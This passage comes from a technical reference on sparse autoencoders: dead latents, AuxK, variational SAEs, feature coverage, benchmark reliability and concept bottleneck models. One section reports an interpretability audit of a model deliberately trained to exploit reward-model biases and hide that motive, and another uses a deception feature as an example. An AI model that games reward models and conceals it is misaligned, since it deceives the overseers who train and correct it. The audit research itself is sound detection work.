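The exponential is positive everywhere and always has a positive slope, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. But the gradient shrinks quickly as the pre-activation falls. Other things being equal, a latent at −10 gets a gradient about 3,000 times smaller than one at −2. The method also roughly doubles the computation.

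Anthropic soon changed its view. In February 2024, it disclosed a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and found that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that several earlier interventions no longer brought meaningful improvements after other changes to training, and it added a notice about this change of view to its posts on ghost gradients. The April recipe used neither ghost gradients nor resampling.

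Gao and colleagues' AuxK is a simpler version of the same idea. It takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and asks them to reconstruct the error e = x − x̂. If ê is their reconstruction, the full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², with α usually 1/32.

Suppose the live latents' reconstruction falls 3 units short along some direction, and a dead latent would output 1 unit along a dictionary direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction. AuxK's extra loss term then turns the dictionary direction towards the missing direction and raises the latent's output. AuxK adds only about 10 per cent to the computation.

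The best-known results for AuxK come from Gao and colleagues in 2024. Without countermeasures, they found up to 90 per cent of latents dead in tests of an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, ended with 7 per cent dead, or more than a million. They attribute the improvement mostly to AuxK combined with starting each encoder direction parallel to its dictionary direction, so the 7 per cent isn't the effect of AuxK alone.

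AuxK is still in common use, although it fails on activations with a large constant offset, where mean-centring works better. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) trained SAEs with AuxK on GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. The SAEs with few active latents per input took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived all of them.

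Anthropic's 2025 recipe instead puts a small penalty on latents that don't fire. The penalty is proportional to how far a latent's pre-activation falls below its learned threshold. If the threshold is 1.1 and the pre-activation is −2, the shortfall is 3.1. The gradient is equally strong at −2 and at −10, so unlike AuxK and ghost gradients, this method also works on latents whose pre-activations are far below zero. Anthropic found it extremely helpful in reducing dead latents. But the gradient contains no information about what the latent should learn. If a latent never fires, on average the gradient raises its bias and turns its encoder weights towards the average activation. The reconstruction error can steer the latent towards a feature only after it fires.

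### How close these methods are to free bits

Free bits is the VAE remedy closest to the SAE methods, because it also sets a minimum level of use. But it only removes part of a penalty, and that would not help a dead SAE latent, which gets no gradient from the ordinary loss. The SAE methods therefore have to supply one.

The minimums also differ. The free-bits allowance applies throughout training, whereas AuxK stops acting on a latent as soon as it fires and resumes only if the latent then stays silent for 10 million tokens. AuxK's minimum is therefore about one firing per 10 million tokens. This lets a latent for a very rare feature stay silent for millions of tokens without interference, but it also means that a low count of dead latents shows very little about how much the dictionary is used.

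### Forcing latents to share the work

Some methods adjust how often SAE latents fire, much as designers of VQ-VAEs try to spread use across the codebook. Equal use has a clear benefit in a VQ-VAE, because the code can convey the most information when all entries are equally common. The argument is weaker for an SAE, because many latents can fire at once with different strengths, and each should fire as often as its feature appears.

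Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, examined SAEs that Gao and colleagues had released. The latents' firing rates closely followed Zipf's law, in which an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, except that the rarest latents fired less often than the law predicts. Ayonrinde suggests that these latents are dying. They fire rarely, so they get few updates, so they become less useful and fire even less.

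The proposed remedy extends AuxK to these latents before they die. It applies to latents in the least-used quarter that fire at less than 60 per cent of the rate the fitted curve predicts. This is closer to codebook balancing than AuxK is, but it doesn't aim for equal use.

Ayonrinde's other method, Feature Choice, reverses the TopK rule. Each latent selects the tokens in the batch on which its pre-activation is highest, rather than each token selecting its top latents. Every latent has a quota of tokens, which practically rules out dead latents.

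Equal quotas worked badly. Quotas that followed Zipf's law recovered over 10 per cent more of the language model's performance when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. This may be because equal quotas force the latents for rare features to fire on tokens that don't contain those features. With the paper's settings, an equal quota makes each latent fire on about 12 of the 1,536 tokens in a batch, but a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 is absent from 86 per cent of batches.

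Zipf quotas reduce this problem but don't remove it. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, the least-used latent would still have to fire on roughly one token in 1,000 under the fitted curve. Guaranteeing that no latents are dead could therefore leave an auditor looking for rare behaviour with latents that can't represent the rarest features cleanly.

### An SAE with a KL term

Baker and Li (2025) tested a variational SAE in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. It samples each latent from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as a VAE does, then keeps only the k latents whose samples are largest in magnitude. Its loss includes a KL term. They hoped that noise would limit how much information each latent could carry, so that fine distinctions between nearly identical latents would disappear first, leaving a dictionary of more general features.

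They used 512-dimensional activations from a one-layer language model. Each SAE had 2,048 latents, with 256 active per token, and was trained with AuxK. For the main comparisons, they trained each version with 13 random seeds, enough for a clear difference to reach a significance of five standard deviations.

Public versions of the variational SAE often fix σ at 1 and never draw a sample. The KL formula from earlier then reduces to

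KL = ½(μ² + 1 − log 1 − 1) = ½μ² for each latent.

This is an ordinary L2 penalty, proportional to the square of each activation. The model has a VAE's loss in name only, because nothing limits the information in a latent. Baker and Li confirmed that the model matches a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty. After they matched five details of the code, such as the initial scale of the decoder, the two differed by only 0.0003 in FVE, well within the variation between seeds.

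The differences were large before that matching. Each detail, including a warm-up of the KL term, had a measurable effect on its own. The released code with its fixed variance reached an FVE of 0.889, while the matched version with the same penalty reached 0.846. Researchers who compare SAE designs without controlling such details could easily attribute the effect of an initialisation to a new loss.

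| Version | KL weight | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK SAE | – | 0.900 |
| TopK SAE with an L2 penalty | – | 0.846 |
| Variational SAE with sampling | 0.0001 | 0.329 |
| Variational SAE with sampling | 0 | 0.351 |

Sampling reduced FVE far more than the L2 penalty did. With a KL weight of 0.0001, FVE fell by 0.571, and at a weight of 0.01 it reached zero. Removing the KL term recovered only 0.022, or 3.9 per cent of the loss at the smaller weight, and sampling caused the rest. Reducing the KL weight, which can prevent collapse in a VAE, therefore helps little here.

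### Why noise scrambles the selection

This variational SAE adds noise before the TopK step, so the noise changes which latents the decoder receives as well as their values. In an ordinary VAE, the decoder receives every latent, and noise changes only their values.

In a trained plain SAE, the median gap between the 256th and 257th largest pre-activations, which sit on either side of the cut-off, was 0.0001. The smallest noise that the variational code allows has a standard deviation of about 0.05. With independent noise of that size added to each, a latent at 0.4999 outranks one at 0.5000 in 49.9 per cent of cases. Swaps would do little harm if they happened only at the cut-off, but every latent gets its own noise, which can push any of hundreds of weak latents into the top 256.

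Baker and Li measured the effect in a model with a noise level of about 0.22. Of the 256 latents selected on a typical token, only 29 per cent were among the 256 with the highest means. Another 24 per cent had a mean of exactly zero, so they were selected only because of the noise. When the researchers passed the same token through the model twice, the two sets of latents sent to the decoder shared about 50, compared with 32 for two random selections.

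They then varied the initial noise level. Overlap is the number of latents in both selections divided by the number in at least one. It is 0.067 by chance and 1 without noise.

| Initial noise (σ) | FVE | Overlap between two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 0.252 | 0.075 |
| 0.223 | 0.471 | 0.109 |
| 0.135 | 0.611 | 0.169 |
| 0.082 | 0.720 | 0.262 |
| 0.050 | 0.749 | 0.292 |

FVE rose with overlap, as expected if scrambling causes the damage. The pattern was similar when the SAE selected the largest activations across a whole batch, so that the number of active latents could vary between tokens. But this correlation can't separate scrambling from the other effects of noise, because changing the noise level changes them all at once.

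An experiment with JumpReLU suggests that noise has other effects, because it harmed reconstruction even when the selection was equally stable. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent fires when it exceeds its own learned threshold, so latents don't compete for a fixed number of places. With strong noise, the number of active latents missed its target of 256 and fell as low as 122. In the runs where the number stayed between 240 and 320, overlap was steady at about 0.71 to 0.72, but FVE ranged from 0.679 to 0.785, compared with 0.921 for the plain version. These runs were exploratory, meaning the researchers designed them after seeing earlier results.

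Baker and Li suggest separating whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires, and designing the noise for the first of these. They did not test this. Their evidence also comes from one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one sparsity level.

### Even usage and good reconstruction

The same experiments show that a count of dead latents is a poor measure of usage. Over a million tokens, 99.3 per cent of the plain SAE's latents fired at least once, so almost none were dead. If all latents had fired equally often, each would have been active on 12.5 per cent of tokens. But 75.4 per cent of the latents fired at less than a tenth of that rate, which makes them near-dead by Baker and Li's measure.

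The L2 penalty nearly eliminated this group, but FVE fell from 0.900 to 0.846, partly because the penalty is lower when latents are duplicated. One latent with activation c incurs a penalty proportional to c². Two latents with the same dictionary direction and activation c/2 each produce the same reconstruction with half the total penalty. More latents are then active without representing anything new, as with free bits when each VAE latent has its own allowance.

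Across nine versions without sampling, those that reconstructed better tended to have more near-dead latents, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Raising the cut-off from a tenth to half of the uniform rate lowered the correlation to 0.78. This analysis was exploratory too, and it doesn't show that the near-dead latents improve the reconstruction. They may be surplus, with the busy quarter of the dictionary producing nearly all of the reconstruction. Still, together with the failure of equal quotas in Ayonrinde's experiments, the correlation is good evidence that even usage is a poor target for training.

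"Near-dead" also has an unusual meaning in an SAE with so many active latents. A latent just below the cut-off here fires on 1.25 per cent of tokens. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, the average latent fires on only 0.1 per cent. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on GPT-2 with around 256 active latents per token began to rely on latents that fire on a large share of tokens. The trade-off between even usage and reconstruction could differ in the much sparser SAEs that most researchers use.

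Tests of how well latents isolate concepts did not settle whether the L2 version has other advantages. On a different language model, Baker and Li compared one plain SAE with one fixed-variance SAE in which only 1,474 of 8,192 latents were alive. After they reduced the plain SAE to the same number of live latents, it scored worse than the fixed-variance SAE on one standard benchmark (0.020 against 0.102) and better on another (0.191 against 0.106). The fixed-variance SAE was trained without AuxK, and its many dead latents suggest that an L2 penalty cannot replace AuxK.

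### A gate that lets each input choose its latents

Noise doesn't have to disrupt the selection of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VAEase, a VAE modified to use different latents for different inputs.

An ordinary VAE tends to lack this ability because an idle latent is standard Gaussian noise, which the decoder has to suppress with a weight of zero. That weight applies to every input, so a latent that is idle on most inputs tends to become useless on the rest.

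The problem is large for the rare feature from earlier, which is 10 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the encoder gives a latent a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 when the feature is present, and outputs the prior when it is absent. A linear decoder with a weight of 10 would reconstruct the feature well, but on the other 999 inputs it would add noise with an average squared error of 100. A weight of zero gives an average squared error of only 0.1 over all inputs, so the decoder does better by ignoring the feature.

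VAEase multiplies each latent by a gate before the decoder receives it:

z̃ = (1 − σ)z

The decoder receives exactly zero when the feature is absent (σ = 1) and 90 per cent of the latent's value when it is present (σ = 0.1). A decoder weight of about 11 compensates for the lost 10 per cent. The squared error on an input with the feature is about 1, or 0.001 averaged over all inputs, and the KL term adds 2.31 nats on one input in 1,000. The latent can therefore represent the rare feature without affecting the reconstruction of other inputs, much as an SAE latent does.

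The gate depends on σ, which the encoder computes without noise, so two passes of the same input open the same gates. In Baker and Li's model, the random sample determines which latents get through. A more complicated decoder could in principle learn to ignore idle latents without a gate, but this is hard. Lu and colleagues added a self-attention layer to the VAE's decoder, but it did not solve the problem on language-model activations. They also warn that giving σ to the decoder as an unrestricted extra input leads to overfitting.

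They tested the idea on artificial data from three separate four-dimensional subspaces. A model that adapts to its input needs four latents for each point, while one that uses the same latents everywhere needs 12. The ordinary VAE used 13 on every subspace. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4, and a TopK SAE used 10, 10 and 7. Their theory also predicts that VAEase's best solution uses the right number of latents in each region of the data, provided the decoder's noise variance approaches zero, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution.

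For language models, they used about 2.1 million activations from a small model in the Pythia family, with 512 dimensions each.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and used the fewest latents. The same was true for text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole passages. The ordinary VAE used the most latents in both cases, as the explanation predicts when different inputs need different latents.

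These results make VAEase the most promising transfer of VAE methods to SAEs so far, but they cover only reconstruction and sparsity. Lu and colleagues chose not to assess whether people can interpret the latents, and average error is a poor measure of how well the model captures rare features. The gate may also bring back a problem that the VAE's noise had avoided. If a latent's gate is closed on every input, the decoder receives zero from it, and its dictionary direction gets almost no gradient, as with a dead SAE latent.

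## Can a dictionary with no dead latents still miss a feature that matters?

A latent is live if something makes it fire, so every latent in a dictionary can be live even if none represents the feature an auditor cares about. Whether a rare feature gets a latent depends partly on how much that latent would lower the loss.

### What a rare feature is worth to an SAE

The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus L times the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty). A feature appears on a share p of inputs, always with size a, in a direction that no other feature uses. Without a latent, it adds a² to the loss whenever it appears. With its own latent at activation z, it adds (a − z)² + Lz. The best activation is z = a − L/2, if a exceeds L/2, and the loss is then La − L²/4. Subtracting this from a² and averaging over all inputs gives

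gain = p(a − L/2)²

For any feature larger than L/2, the gain is positive no matter how small p is, so rarity alone doesn't rule a feature out as it can in a linear VAE. Rarity does lower the feature's rank when latents are scarce.

| Feature | Gain at L = 1 | Gain at L = 2 | Gain at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 10, on 0.1% of inputs | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.072 |
| Size 2, on 10% of inputs | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.025 |

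The last free latent goes to the smaller, common feature at L = 2 but to the larger, rare one at L = 3. This happens because the penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, which removes a larger share of small activations.

Missing the rare feature barely changes the average reconstruction error. If the activations have a total variance of 100, the omission lowers the FVE by only 0.001, but it leaves a squared error of 100 on the inputs where the feature appears.

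Both p and a describe the SAE's training data. If the feature never appears there, p is zero and a larger dictionary won't help. A feature that has little effect on the activation's length can also have a large effect on behaviour. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this near a network's readout, the final linear layer that turns an activation into a score for each possible output. If the readout stretches one direction by 100 and leaves another unchanged, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error in the second.

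They planted known features in artificial data, applied this kind of stretching, and measured the average cosine similarity between the true directions and the ones an SAE learned. The similarity was 0.506 on the stretched data and 0.913 after they removed the stretching. When they planted the features in the stretched space instead, removing the stretching lowered the similarity from 0.836 to 0.482. The best scale therefore depends on how the network arranges its features, which is usually unknown.

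### Common features that take many latents

Some features occupy more than one dimension. For example, the days of the week can lie around a circle. Researchers call such a feature a manifold. An SAE can cover it with a few latents or with dozens that each fire on a short arc.

In September 2025, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked whether this could use up a dictionary. They treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature i appears on a share pᵢ of inputs and has nᵢ latents, the SAE minimises

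Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it appears. If every feature is a single direction of equal size, the best solution gives one latent to each of the N most common features. A manifold can change this, because its loss may keep falling slowly as it gets more latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents covered the manifold, and none of them would count as dead.

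Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents representing it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found by a dictionary with N latents grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features.

We don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, but the evidence so far suggests they probably don't. Michaud and colleagues did measure a β of about 0.05 on artificial six- to eight-dimensional spheres that could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But those spheres were hollow, meaning the feature always had the same strength. When its strength varied, which the researchers consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension.

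Their estimate of α also looks too high. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, latents' firing rates fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74. They take this to mean that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these rates imply an α below zero. The SAEs would then be outside the harmful range, although the firing rates of latents may not match the frequencies of features.

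An SAE can scatter a manifold over many latents without losing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) planted 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained TopK SAEs to reconstruct mixtures of them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best within a limited range of sparsity. Outside that range, the structure was still recoverable from the trained SAE, but an auditor who inspects latents one at a time would miss it.

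### General latents with gaps

Feature absorption leaves a gap in a latent that otherwise seems to work. Suppose a model has one direction for deception and a perpendicular one for lying about test results, and the second feature never appears without the first. When both are present with strength 1, two separate latents have activations totalling 2, while a single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latent, and training stops the general deception latent from firing on these inputs.

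Neither latent is dead and the reconstruction is perfect, but an auditor who watches only the deception latent misses every lie about test results. In a harmless case from an SAE on Gemma 2, a latent that seems to represent words starting with S doesn't fire on "short". Matryoshka SAEs, one attempted remedy, require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation alone, so gaps in general latents add more to the reconstruction error.

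### Larger and more specialised dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether small dictionaries leave features out by copying latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. A latent that lowered the reconstruction error carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, while one that raised the error duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented.

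When latents from a 1,536-latent SAE on GPT-2 were added to a 768-latent one, those that improved reconstruction mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE. The researchers then kept doubling the dictionary size up to 12,288 latents, and at each step the added latents improved reconstruction on average. Part of a small SAE's error therefore comes from features that it omits entirely.

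Larger dictionaries can lose general features, however. If objects come in three colours and three shapes, an SAE with six latents can represent each colour and each shape, so two latents fire per object. An SAE with nine latents can represent each combination instead, so only one latent fires per object and none stands for "blue" alone. Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. For example, a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

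Another approach makes rare features count for more during training. Muhamed and colleagues presented specialised SAEs at the NAACL conference in 2025 that use specialised sampling and a "tilted" loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues credit these SAEs with better access to rare concepts. Sampling more text from a relevant domain raises p. If the rare feature in the table appeared ten times as often, its gain at L = 2 would be 0.81, well above the common feature's gain.

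A tilted loss replaces the average loss with (1/t) log E[exp(t × loss)], which gives more weight to inputs with large errors. At t = 0.05, missing the rare feature adds 2.75 to the loss instead of 0.1, while missing the common one adds 0.44 instead of 0.4. Unlike targeted sampling, this doesn't require the auditor to know in advance where the rare feature appears. But the tilted loss also gives more weight to corrupted text and anything else the SAE reconstructs badly.

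### Othello, where the features are known

For most networks, nobody has a list of the true features. For a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, the state of the board provides a partial list, since the network needs to keep track of it. *Research Report*, a blog post on alternative ways of making SAEs sparse, describes an early experiment on such a network. Linear probes tested whether each square was empty, held the player's own piece or held an opponent's piece, which made 180 combinations of square and state. On the vast majority of these, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9, meaning that they ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 90 per cent of the time. The best SAE had single latents that reached 0.9 for only 33 of the combinations.

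The author then tried other SAE designs on the same task. The best plain TopK SAE had individual latents for 34 board states, and 15.1 per cent of its latents were dead. A leaky version, which shrinks the activations outside the top k to a small value instead of removing them, had no dead latents and covered 45 board states with the same reconstruction error. Eliminating dead latents may have helped, but about three-quarters of the board states still had no latent. The author tuned each design informally, so the ranking is tentative.

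The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the probes had labels for every square and the SAEs had none. An SAE may also represent the board in units other than single squares. For example, one latent in the original experiment seemed to track lines of adjacent white pieces. A low count therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

### An audit that needed a missing concept

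In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared SAEs with their own text explainer in the closest test to a real safety audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. The model exploited the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

The target was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training then taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to do more than find a few odd behaviours and establish that the target had learned that these behaviours exploited known biases in reward models.

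In an earlier experiment, AI agents succeeded at this audit with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one whose training data omitted the synthetic documents. The first SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the SAE and the explainer on generic data. Both read the same layer, just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias.

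The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target and, depending on the run, use the SAE, the explainer or a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated on 22 hand-graded reports.

The SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate in any combination of tools. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the concept of reward-model bias that connected them. With the explainer, agents could identify the motive even without the training data. When they could search only the first-stage data, which contained the synthetic documents, search alone worked well and the explainer added nothing.

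Since earlier work had found the feature at this layer, the SAE's coverage is probably at fault. Chocolate and recipes are common in generic text, but the concept of reward-model bias is so rare there that p in the gain formula is close to zero, and reviving dead latents wouldn't raise it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that explainers are better in general. The explainer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study, while the SAE had no comparable advantage. The experiment also tested only one target with one hidden motive.

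### Latents that only look wasted

Many SAEs have dense latents, which fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens and are hard to interpret from examples. They can look as wasteful as dead latents, and some researchers suspected that they were a by-product of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the dense latents' directions from the activations of a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the network itself.

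Many dense latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent's activation can't be negative, so a property that varies in both directions along a line needs two latents. Sun and colleagues found dense latents that track a token's position, its part of speech, and the first letter of likely next words. Others affect how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words.

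Some dense latents in the middle layers seem to track whichever topic is active. One pair separated casino facts from a search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which side's examples the resulting text matched. The verdict was "unclear" at most about 5 per cent of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent of the time when they came from other texts. A fixed label would therefore describe these latents badly, and an auditor who discarded them as noise would lose information.

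Dead latents can also be harmless. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues examined a group of at most about 100 whose dictionary directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Each neighbour was dead on more than 250 million tokens. Reviving a near-copy of a live latent would add almost nothing. However, the group was a tiny fraction of the dictionary, and the earlier ESM3 results show that dead latents aren't always surplus.

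### Tests with planted features

With artificial data, researchers can count exactly how many features an SAE misses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active on each input. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones, then checked which directions it had learned.

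In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. The dictionaries had enough latents for every feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain why they missed so many.

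One plausible reason is overlap between features. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, the other features active on an input shift the reading along any given direction by about 0.5, while a feature's own strength is about 1. For a feature active on one input in 10,000, false signals would then far outnumber true ones. The gain formula leaves out this overlap because it assumes each feature has its own direction.

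Factors other than a feature's frequency also affect whether a dictionary recovers it. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but a related design called BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment, with 128 planted features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when the number of active latents rose from 20 to 50.

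*SynthSAEBench* supports the same conclusion about reconstruction with more elaborate artificial data, which has correlations and hierarchies among more than 16,000 planted features. SAEs that use matching pursuit to choose latents one at a time reconstructed these activations better by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

### Whether standard metrics would reveal the gap

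Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B under three restrictions, to test how well an SAE scores when most of what it could learn is fixed at random. The first restriction froze the dictionary directions at their random starting values, the second froze the encoder directions at theirs, and the third kept each dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token. Single-latent probing measures how well the best latent identifies a concept such as a text's language, with 0.5 being chance. Causal editing measures whether changing latents alters one fact the model states, such as a city's country, without altering others.

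| SAE | FVE | Single-latent probing | Five-latent probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Dictionary kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

In the fully trained SAE, 0.1 per cent of latents were dead, compared with 0.5 per cent when the dictionary was random and 1 per cent when the encoder was random. An SAE can therefore keep nearly every latent alive without learning any of its dictionary directions.

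The paper's claim that these baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across models and layers, full training gave a significantly higher FVE in all 30 comparisons, and significantly better results in 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The third restriction also leaves room for substantial learning. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have one of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fixed random dictionary is a more convincing baseline, and it came within 0.03 of the trained SAE on single-latent probing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a common concept by chance.

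*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite, and found two of them unfit for use. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents removes a bias from a probe. On artificial data, it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting latents damages the probe for one concept more than the probes for related ones. At its usual setting, its scores had about zero correlation with the share of true structure recovered. When more latents were deleted, both metrics' scores fell as training went on.

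A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable metric, but it is poor at revealing a missing feature. An SAE with random weights scored 0.745, compared with 0.881 for a trained one. Shuffling the trained SAE's dictionary directions didn't change its score, because the test uses only the encoder. In a similar probing test on planted features, nearly every trained SAE reached an accuracy above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, yet the average similarity between the learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

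Automated interpretability scores can't detect a missing feature, because they are computed only from latents in the dictionary. A language model describes each sampled latent, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the latent fires. Probing could reveal that a feature is missing, but only if someone already suspects the feature and has labelled examples of it. Even then, a failure on one dataset would barely change an average over 113.

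## When does a concept bottleneck model ignore its own concepts?

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), people name and label the concepts before training, whereas auditors of a sparse autoencoder have to work out afterwards which features it learned. Even so, a CBM's answer may not depend on its concepts in the way their names suggest. If the model has a side channel that bypasses the concepts, the head (the part that predicts the answer) may use that channel alone and ignore the concepts, much as a strong decoder ignores its code. The opposite failure is leakage, where training fills spare capacity in the concept values with information that the concepts' names don't cover.

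An ignored concept is harder to spot than a collapsed latent. A collapsed latent has a KL near zero, but a concept is trained on its own labels, so the model can predict it accurately even when the head gives that prediction no weight.

### Three ways to train the model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three training schemes.

| Scheme | Encoder's loss | Head's loss | What the scheme rewards |
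|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept error | Error on the answer, given the true concepts | Accurate concepts and a head that takes them at face value |
| Sequential | Concept error | Error on the answer, given the finished encoder's predictions | A head that exploits any pattern in the predicted values |
| Joint | λ × concept error + error on the answer | The same combined loss | Concept values that help predict the answer, even at some cost in accuracy |

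The schemes were tested on two tasks, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and identifying 200 bird species in photographs from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the X-rays, every scheme did about as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9 per cent of photographs, the independent model 24.0 per cent, the sequential model 24.3 per cent and an ordinary network 17.5 per cent.

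The joint model's advantage may come partly from leakage, since only joint training rewards the encoder for putting information about the answer into the concept values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this with single-concept models. The independent and sequential models predicted the answer about as well as a head that received the true concept, as expected if their concept values carry no other information about the answer.

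### Correcting a concept as a test of use

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept with its true value and the head recalculates the answer. If the head ignores the concept, the answer stays the same. If it uses the concept as its name suggests, corrections should make the answers more accurate on average.

In Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiment, correcting two concepts per image reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on grades from 0 to 3. The independent model started with slightly more error than the others but had the least once all ten concepts were corrected, because its head had trained on true concept values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because its head had learned to use something other than the named concepts.

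Parisini and colleagues point out that a poor response to interventions shows that a CBM leaks, but a good response doesn't rule out leakage. A model with a side channel can also respond well to interventions and still take much of its information from outside the concepts.

### Models with a side channel

Designers add side channels because the named concepts rarely contain everything needed for the answer. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel makes it impossible to change one concept cleanly, because the channel may also carry information about that concept.

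Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run the model twice on each input, once normally and once in "bottleneck mode", which replaces the side channel's content with a fixed value, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which both runs give the same answer. A score of 1 means the side channel never changes the answer.

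They tested five designs on CelebA, where the models predicted attributes such as "young" from other facial attributes, and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even for digit sums, where the concepts (the two digits) fully determine the answer, and even when the head was flexible enough to add them. The concepts were neglected capacity in the sense used earlier. A VAE's KL term penalises use of the code, but the loss here penalises neither the concepts nor the side channel, so nothing in it favours the concepts.

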